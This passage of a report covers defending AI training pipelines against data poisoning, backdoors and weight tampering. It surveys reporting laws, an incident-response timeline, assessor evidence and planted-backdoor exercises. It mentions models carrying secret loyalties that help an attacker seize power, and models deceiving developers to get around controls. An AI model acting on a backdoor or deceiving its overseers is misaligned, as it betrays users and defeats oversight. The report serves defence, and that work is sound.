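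| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | A severe incident affecting the product's security, or a flaw that attackers are using | Warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 | Possibly |

Most developers fall outside the rules for large models. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which gives about 10²⁴ for the main run of the larger Olmo 3 model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above ten times that number (10²⁵), and the two American laws start at a hundred times that number (10²⁶). The American laws count the original training as well as later fine-tuning, so a small company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model should ask a lawyer whether it is covered.

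Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A backdoor that the developer finds before anyone uses it has caused none of these. Article 73 relies on the same definition, but the article matters less for now because the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

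The European Commission's code is less clear. Its examples of a serious cybersecurity breach include the theft of weights and cyberattacks, but not changes to weights. Its glossary defines the theft of weights to include unauthorised access to them in secure storage, so an outsider who opened the store to replace a file would seem to meet the definition. It is harder to say whether an employee who misused legitimate access would, and poisoned data that arrived through a normal purchase involves no access to the weights. The code also applies only where the developer's own model played some part in the breach, and the Act's definitions, which require harm, take precedence over the code's.

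Given this uncertainty, a company that has signed the code would be prudent to report a confirmed change. The code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and it lets a company note in the report which facts it does not yet have. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

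In California and New York, an unauthorised change to weights counts as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model with a secret loyalty might meet that description before it hurt anyone, but a coding assistant with a simple backdoor probably would not.

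SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The RAISE Act gives them 72 hours from when they either determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to postpone a report by prolonging the investigation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

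In both states, developers above that revenue level must also publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. A harmless change might therefore need no incident report but still show that the developer had failed to follow its framework.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may apply more broadly than any of the AI laws, because an incident that could undermine a product's security can be reportable before it does any damage. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The first report is due within 24 hours of learning of the incident, so a company that sells a coding assistant in the EU would have little time to get legal advice on whether altered weights qualify.

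As of mid-November 2026, US federal law did not generally require AI developers to report such incidents, and Donald Trump's AI task force was still discussing national standards, according to CNA. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once detailed regulations take effect. Executive Gov reported that the administration had delayed those regulations until May 2026. Operators will need to check whether they now apply.

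### Sharing information with other developers

A report to a regulator may stay confidential for months. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due in January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Other developers need the technical details much sooner to search for the same poisoned text or stolen account.

The US government has proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, for this kind of exchange, but it does not appear to have launched yet. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that Nick Andersen, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, could not say when the center would be finished. Cybersecurity Dive added that government agencies were still circulating a draft memo on how to set it up.

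The planned centre may not suit AI developers even if it opens. Banerjee and Aarne object that the federal plan concentrates on critical industries that use AI rather than the companies that build it. They want the centre to include the main developers, cloud companies and security agencies, so that developers can share information about attack methods and the agencies can warn them about ongoing operations. They also point out that existing exemptions from competition law may not protect rival companies that exchange details of data poisoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement for companies to share information, but Banerjee and Aarne think the agreement lacks government participation and adequate legal protection.

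Other bodies with similar names have different jobs. Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026, coordinates repairs to software flaws that AI models discover, according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It could help if an intruder got in through such a flaw, but it isn't meant to deal with poisoned data or altered weights. ANCHOR-CI, a set of advisory councils that CISA created the same month, deals with critical infrastructure in general, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*.

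The closest existing channel for reporting tampering may be CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which published a guide to sharing AI incidents in January 2025. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) says that companies can report voluntarily by email and that the guide's checklist covers what happened, how the company detected it, and which systems and users it affected. A developer should confirm that the email address still works before an emergency. It should also check whether the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is still in force, because it was due to expire in December 2026.

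### The example team's first three days

The example team released version 1.1 of its coding assistant to 40 customers three weeks ago. The release was late, so the colleague approved the hash of the training data without rerunning the engineer's scripts. Today the colleague reruns them and gets a different hash.

The hash tree points to one of the eight files. Twelve answers in it, all about storing passwords, differ from the version the seller delivered. The logs show that the engineer's account edited the file at 02:14, before the colleague approved it. The approved hash therefore covered the altered answers, and no alert fired.

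| Hours since discovery | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The colleague phones the founder. They tell nobody else and stay off the team's chat. |
| 0:15 | They pause training and releases, switch off automatic deletion and ask the rental company to preserve its login records. |
| 0:30 | They copy the logs, data and checkpoints to a new account, hash the copies and both sign the list. |
| 1:30 | Using a new laptop, the founder revokes every credential on the permissions list and ends all open sessions. The colleague checks that each old credential fails. |
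| 2:00 | The founder phones the engineer, who says they were asleep at 02:14. The engineer hands over their laptop and answers questions, but gets no new login yet. |
| 2:30 | The colleague traces the altered file to version 1.1, two compressed copies and 3,000 generated examples meant for version 1.2. Two customers have also fine-tuned version 1.1. |
| 3:30 | The founder and colleague confirm that version 1.0 is known-good, put it back on the server and remove version 1.1 from the download page. |
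| 4:00 | They phone the two customers who fine-tuned the assistant and email the other 38. They also ask the seller to compare its copy of the data. |
| 6:00 | An outside lawyer checks which laws and contracts require a report. |
| 20:00 | If the lawyer thinks the Cyber Resilience Act applies, the founder sends the first warning, four hours before the deadline. |
| 30:00 | The colleague finishes testing both versions on password tasks, and the team sends customers the results. |
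| 48:00 | The training service starts again from the downloaded model, using the seller's original delivery and a clean software image. |
| 70:00 | The founder sends any fuller reports due at 72 hours and gives customers a third update. |

Version 1.1 stayed available for three and a half hours after the discovery. The founder could have removed it at once, but that might have warned an intruder who still had working credentials. Customers had already been using it for three weeks, so a few more hours added little risk. If the twelve answers had contained code that attacked customers' machines directly, the founder should have removed the version within minutes.

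Version 1.0 is known-good because its files match their signed hashes, the colleague reran the scripts for its data, and the team finished it before the first unexplained login. If that login had come earlier, the team would have had to take the assistant offline and retrain the model before bringing it back.

In the first email, the team tells customers that somebody changed twelve training examples and that it does not yet know whether the assistant writes unsafe code as a result. It asks them to return to version 1.0 and list any password-handling code written since the release. The team does not yet ask them to review that code. In the colleague's test, version 1.1 makes password errors in 8% of its answers and version 1.0 in 3%. About 320 answers from each version are enough to detect a difference of that size, so in the second email the team asks customers to begin the review and describes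 the flaw to look for.

The team still doesn't know whether the engineer or a thief changed the file. A login from an unfamiliar address would point towards theft, but an insider could also log in from such an address. Until the team can settle the question using the rental company's records or the laptop, the engineer can explain the code and help write tests, while the colleague from the other project approves the new data and a contractor runs the training.

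## Judging whether a pipeline is secure enough

How secure a pipeline needs to be depends on who might attack it. Banerjee and Aarne propose three levels of integrity protection, numbered to match RAND's scale for weight theft. SL3 covers criminal groups and disgruntled employees, with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million. SL4 covers the standard operations of many intelligence agencies, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the strongest states, with 1,000 people, several years and nearly $1 billion. The example team can hope to stop some SL3 attackers, while a frontier developer has to plan for all three levels.

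These levels describe attackers. An assessor still has to find out whether a particular pipeline would stop one.

### What to ask for at each stage

The assessor should pick one released model and ask the developer to trace it back to its original data. If the developer picks, it may choose the model with the tidiest records.

| Stage | Evidence to ask for | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The stored originals, the record of every change to one batch, and recent canary results | A statement that the seller is reputable |
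| Downloads | The lock file, and a software image rebuilt from it while the assessor watches | A clean scan reported on the download page |
| Access | An exported list of permissions, and a failed attempt to overwrite a test checkpoint from an ordinary account | A policy that changes need two approvals |
| Training | A replay of segments that the assessor picks after receiving all the hashes | A chart of falling training loss |
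| Testing | The same tests run on a copy with a planted backdoor | A report that says "no backdoors found" |
| Release | Hashes that the assessor computes from the files customers download | A valid signature from an unidentified signer |
| Alerts and response | Last quarter's alerts, with who answered each one and when | An incident plan that nobody has rehearsed |

Without logs, a policy shows only what the developer intended. To check a two-approval rule, the assessor should take the list of changes from the storage system and check that each one has two matching approvals. A list from the approval system would leave out the changes that bypassed it. If 5% of changes lacked the required approvals, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample that size would probably miss a single bypass among 10,000 changes, so software should compare the complete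 lists of changes and approvals.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to cover training, validation, deployment and updates, and to look for controls on data handling, model access and the integrity of updates. It also suggests examining outside certificates, such as SOC 2 and ISO 42001 reports. These can save work, but the assessor has to check their scope, because a certificate that covers only a company's customer service systems is not evidence that its training machines are secure.

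The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a "key question" for each risk, such as how an organisation makes sure that nobody has tampered with its training data. These questions are a good start to an interview, but a supplier can answer them all confidently without giving evidence, so the assessor should ask for the log entry or test result behind each answer. The Centre also warns that comparing data with reference data is worthless if someone has altered the reference data too. It recommends writing audit rights into contracts, which the example team should do before it pays the data seller, while it still has some bargaining power.

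Some of this evidence, especially the filter rules, would help an attacker. The assessor can read it on the developer's machines without keeping a copy.

### Planting a harmless change

An assessor can check from records whether staff followed the controls. To test whether the controls detect tampering, an authorised team can plant a harmless change while the assessor times the response.

Two people outside the team under test should authorise the exercise in writing. They keep a private list of every planted item, with its hash and instructions for removing it, and either of them can stop the exercise. The planted items go into a copy of the pipeline where possible. The release system should block the hashes of all planted items, so that an item nobody notices cannot reach a customer.

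An exercise might include these changes. The time limits are suggestions:

| Planted change | What should catch it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty examples with an invented trigger phrase, added to a seller's delivery | The data filter or AI monitor | Before training starts |
| A slightly lower filter threshold, set from an engineer's account | The search for changes without approval | 30 minutes |
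| An extra harmless package in the software image | The comparison with the lock file | Before a job uses the image |
| An older checkpoint under the latest one's name | The hash check at loading | Before training resumes |
| Logging switched off on one machine | The missing "still running" entries | Five minutes |
| A backdoor that prints a fixed phrase, trained into a copy of the model | The release tests | Before approval |

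For each change, the assessor records when the first alert fired, when a person read it, when somebody paused the affected work and who was told. The assessor also checks whether responders traced every file made from the altered item. The times are recorded separately because a pipeline can do well on one and fail on the next. In June 2026, OpenAI's tool raised an alert and responders found the cause, yet the test continued, which would have passed as a success in an exercise that measured only detection.

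A discovery made by luck, like the one Tian Keyu's former colleagues describe at ByteDance, also needs a separate entry because it is not evidence that the team's controls worked.

Exercises are better at exposing weak controls than at showing that controls are strong. If a team catches all five planted changes of one kind, it can rule out only detection rates below about 55%, at 95% confidence. A single miss can be more informative, because the team can find the cause, fix it, and repeat the test.

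Staff should know that exercises happen but not when. Because someone may then dismiss a real attack as an exercise, responders should treat every alert as real until one of the two organisers confirms otherwise.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to run such exercises at frontier companies. Because few teams have both skills, intelligence agency teams would try to break into the infrastructure, while specialist firms would start with some access and try to corrupt a model. In the first round, the specialists would have full access and know the defences. They would then lose these advantages round by round, which would show how much protection the defenders need before they start to win.

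The precedent they cite is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency (NSA) team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. The weaknesses the team found led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

The specialists would attack replica systems, because tampering with a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether replicas are realistic enough. They also don't know how to test pre-training attacks, since the poison has to survive all the later stages. Running the whole pipeline on a small model could at least show whether the poison gets past the filters, but it would provide less evidence about whether a larger model would keep the behaviour after post-training.

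IFP's policy brief *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot that would include similar tests of leading laboratories' data selection and later training. Like Banerjee and Aarne's programme, the pilot is a proposal, so it has produced no detection rates.

### What the main guidance requires

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published the allied agencies' paper on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026, so citations give different dates. The current version lists seven partner agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American partner is the NSA, not CISA. New Zealand's NCSC hosts a copy that lists the same seven agencies.

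The paper advises organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems, keep a register of approved model versions and require an inventory of each system's components. It also says that preventing data risks often works better than detecting them. Each organisation decides which measures to adopt, so the paper sets no standard that a developer could pass or fail.

NIST, the US standards institute, is similarly flexible in SP 800-218A, which adds practices for generative AI to its general advice on secure software. The Printer Working Group (2024), an industry standards body, explains in slides that organisations may adapt, customise or omit items according to their risks. A developer could therefore claim to follow the document while leaving out the most important control, so an assessor should ask which items were omitted and why.

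RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker, but it covers theft rather than tampering. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to the techniques behind AI progress. It lists 44 ways to attack them and defines another five levels, but it also deals with unauthorised disclosure.

A pipeline that is well protected against theft may be less well protected against tampering. A strict limit on outgoing traffic would slow or expose the theft of the larger Olmo 3 model, which takes up 64 gigabytes. The limit would not stop an attacker from poisoning the model, because they only have to get a small amount of text in, and 250 documents of the length Banerjee and Aarne assume would take up roughly one megabyte. Controls on who can log in and what software can run help against both theft and tampering.

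### Whether an integrity standard now exists

Banerjee and Aarne overstate parts of their claim that there is no equivalent of RAND's framework that maps the threats to integrity, defines security levels or gives concrete guidance on defence.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) includes poisoning and supply-chain tampering in a wider classification of AI threats. The allied agencies' paper links most of its risks to entries in a NIST catalogue of attacks. It also gives concrete guidance, as does the Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which covers provenance, data integrity and secure training environments. However, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still calls for new frameworks and for measures of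 how far users can verify a model.

The closest match to an integrity standard is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They list integrity as an objective alongside confidentiality and availability, and recognise that an attacker could poison a model through its inputs.

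It requires all outside data to go first to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. A detector screens the data for poisoning, and people review either everything it flags or a sample large enough to check the detector. The developer keeps examples of the attacks it finds. It also records which version of the detector screened each dataset, so that it can rescan old data when detection improves. The example team could follow this last rule by adding one line to each delivery's record.

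Other rules protect the weights. Machines with direct access to the weights may run only tested and signed code, nobody may write code interactively on those machines, and sensitive operations need two authorised people.

The draft has large gaps as a test of integrity. It covers only the highest level, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and leaves defences specific to misaligned AI for a later version. Thiergart and colleagues also say that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A developer could therefore follow every rule and still train on poisoned data that screening missed.

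Banerjee and Aarne's claim now holds only for graded levels, since none of these documents sets out integrity requirements that rise from SL3 to SL5. Banerjee and Aarne list topics that such a standard should cover, including provenance, access control and checks on deployed weights, but they do not say how well a developer must do on each to reach a given level. Until somebody does, a claim to be "at SL3 for integrity" has no agreed meaning, so an assessor should report results for each control and each kind of attacker.

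### Independent assessments of leading developers

Published assessments of frontier models may measure something other than pipeline integrity. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, tests whether widely available jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) can get models to help with weapons or hacking. Multiple frontier models did not meet FAR.AI's minimal standard.

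That is useful to know, but a model that refused every one of those prompts could still contain a backdoor. A buyer should not treat a good score as evidence about the developer's data, accounts or checkpoints.

METR examined internal records at OpenAI to investigate how the agents behaved during one incident, but it did not test whether an employee could alter a dataset unnoticed. When a developer says outsiders have assessed its security, a buyer should ask which systems the assessors could access, whether they tried to change anything, and what the developer withheld from them.

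### The dispute over what to protect first

Banerjee and Aarne put poisoned training data first among routes of attack and states first among attackers. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, starts from the worst case, in which poisoned data gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty and the system helps the attacker seize power.

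Jaushin Lee, who runs the security company Zentera Systems, describes a different pattern in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*. He says that most current incidents hit developers' everyday tools and public package sites, while altered weights appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. In one campaign, called Phantom Raven, attackers publish malware under the names of nonexistent packages that AI coding tools sometimes recommend.

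If a company could fund only one project, Lee would usually recommend dividing its network so that a compromised machine cannot reach the others, which limits the damage from attacks nobody predicted. Lee has a product to sell and gives no incident counts, but the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks fit his description well. He also warns against assuming that attacks on weights will stay theoretical.

Public evidence of tampering is limited. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that attackers already poison training data and cites 2025 research in which several organisations had been victims, but it does not name them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* reports that most AI-related breaches in 2025 compromised data and that nearly a third disrupted operations. The compromised data could have been stolen or altered, so these figures do not show how often attackers tampered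 with it.

Undetected attacks would also bias the record. Malware in a package is often discovered when it crashes a machine or when stolen data appears for sale, but poisoned data may produce no such event. Banerjee adds in a newsletter post that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to, so the most successful operations may never become known.

If n attacks of one kind take place, and each has a probability q of being discovered and made public, the public record will contain about n · q of them. With 200 package attacks at a q of 50% and 100 poisoning attacks at a q of 1%, the record would show about 100 package attacks and one poisoning attack. Package attacks would look 100 times as common as poisoning attacks when they were only twice as common. If the record showed no poisoning attacks, then at 95% confidence there could still have been up to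 about 300 if q were 1%, but no more than four if q were 50%.

This argument is a reason to measure q, but it doesn't show that hidden attacks exist, because the record would also be empty if no poisoning had occurred. Planted-change exercises estimate how often developers would discover an attack, and scanning old datasets with newer detectors might find attacks that developers missed.

The right priority also depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose the yearly chance of poisoning is between 0.01% and 1%, and a measure would halve it. If poisoning would cost the example team $1 million, the measure is worth between $50 and $5,000 a year. If it would cost a frontier developer and its customers $10 billion, the measure is worth between $500,000 and $50 million a year. Of the two, only the small team can reasonably wait for better evidence before spending heavily.

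Part of the disagreement arises because the writers have different companies in mind. Lee advises software companies against building a physically separate network for every development group, because of the expense. Thiergart and colleagues require a network with no outside connections, because they expect an attacker with a state's resources. Both can be right about their own cases, and they would agree on much of what to spend money on first, since even the state attack that Banerjee and Aarne imagine begins with engineers' stolen passwords.

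### An order of work for the example team

The costs here are rough estimates for a first release:

1. **Secure the accounts.** Everyone logs in with a physical key, and the team removes unused permissions and permanent credentials. A stolen login can reach almost everything else on this list. This takes about a day.
2. **Fix and isolate downloads.** The team uses safetensors files, a lock file, a one-week wait for new packages and a test machine without passwords. This takes up to two days and would have kept out the LiteLLM malware.
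3. **Keep the originals and require a second approval.** The colleague approves data, prompts and releases. Setting this up takes about three days, then an hour or two a week. Without the original data, the team could not rebuild a clean model.
4. **Set up the six alert rules and an outside log store.** This takes about two days. The rules make little noise, and the logs let the team investigate an intrusion that the earlier measures failed to stop.
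5. **Scan all 50,000 purchased examples.** Reviewing false alarms takes about 42 hours. Small companies are more likely to lose passwords than to face a deliberate poisoner, so this comes after the account and software checks. It also catches ordinary bad code.
6. **Test the finished model, including a copy with planted backdoors.** This takes about a week per release. It comes after the data scan because checking the data worked better in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.
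7. **Repeat the training at a second rental company.** This roughly doubles the training bill and detects only tampering on the machines, so the team should do it last or skip it.

The first six take about 18 working days. A team that can spare only six should do the first three.

### An order of work for a frontier developer

1. **Close direct routes to data, filters, checkpoints and live prompts.** Changes go through an approval system that executives and administrators cannot bypass. This helps against thieves, insiders and states. Reviewing 200 changes a day takes about four full-time staff.
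2. **Record activity centrally and give the people on call the power to pause it.** Filling one post at all hours takes about five people. Without these records, the developer could not investigate tampering that it discovered months later.
3. **Isolate and screen outside data, and keep the filters secret.** A state can attack through public data without breaking in. The same checks should cover post-training data. The costs include slower work and the good documents that the filters wrongly discard.
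4. **Run planted-change exercises.** These need a small permanent team and a replica of the pipeline. They come fourth because the developer needs logs and filters before it can test them, and the results should decide where the next money goes.
5. **Audit the model throughout training.** Banerjee and Aarne recommend automated tests of both behaviour and internal activity at every checkpoint. They warn that thorough audits of very large models take a great deal of computing power, so the developer may have to run the most expensive tests only at the end of each stage.
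6. **Make training repeatable.** At the slowdown measured in *ReplayAudit*, this would add four to six days to a 45-day run. It ranks low because those tests were only short fine-tunes, and because a replay does not reveal poison already in the data.
7. **Build towards SL5 hardware and facilities.** This is probably the most expensive item and will take the longest to pay off. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers need years to develop security features, so a developer that wants them by 2029 has to start negotiating now, while it is still working on the first item.
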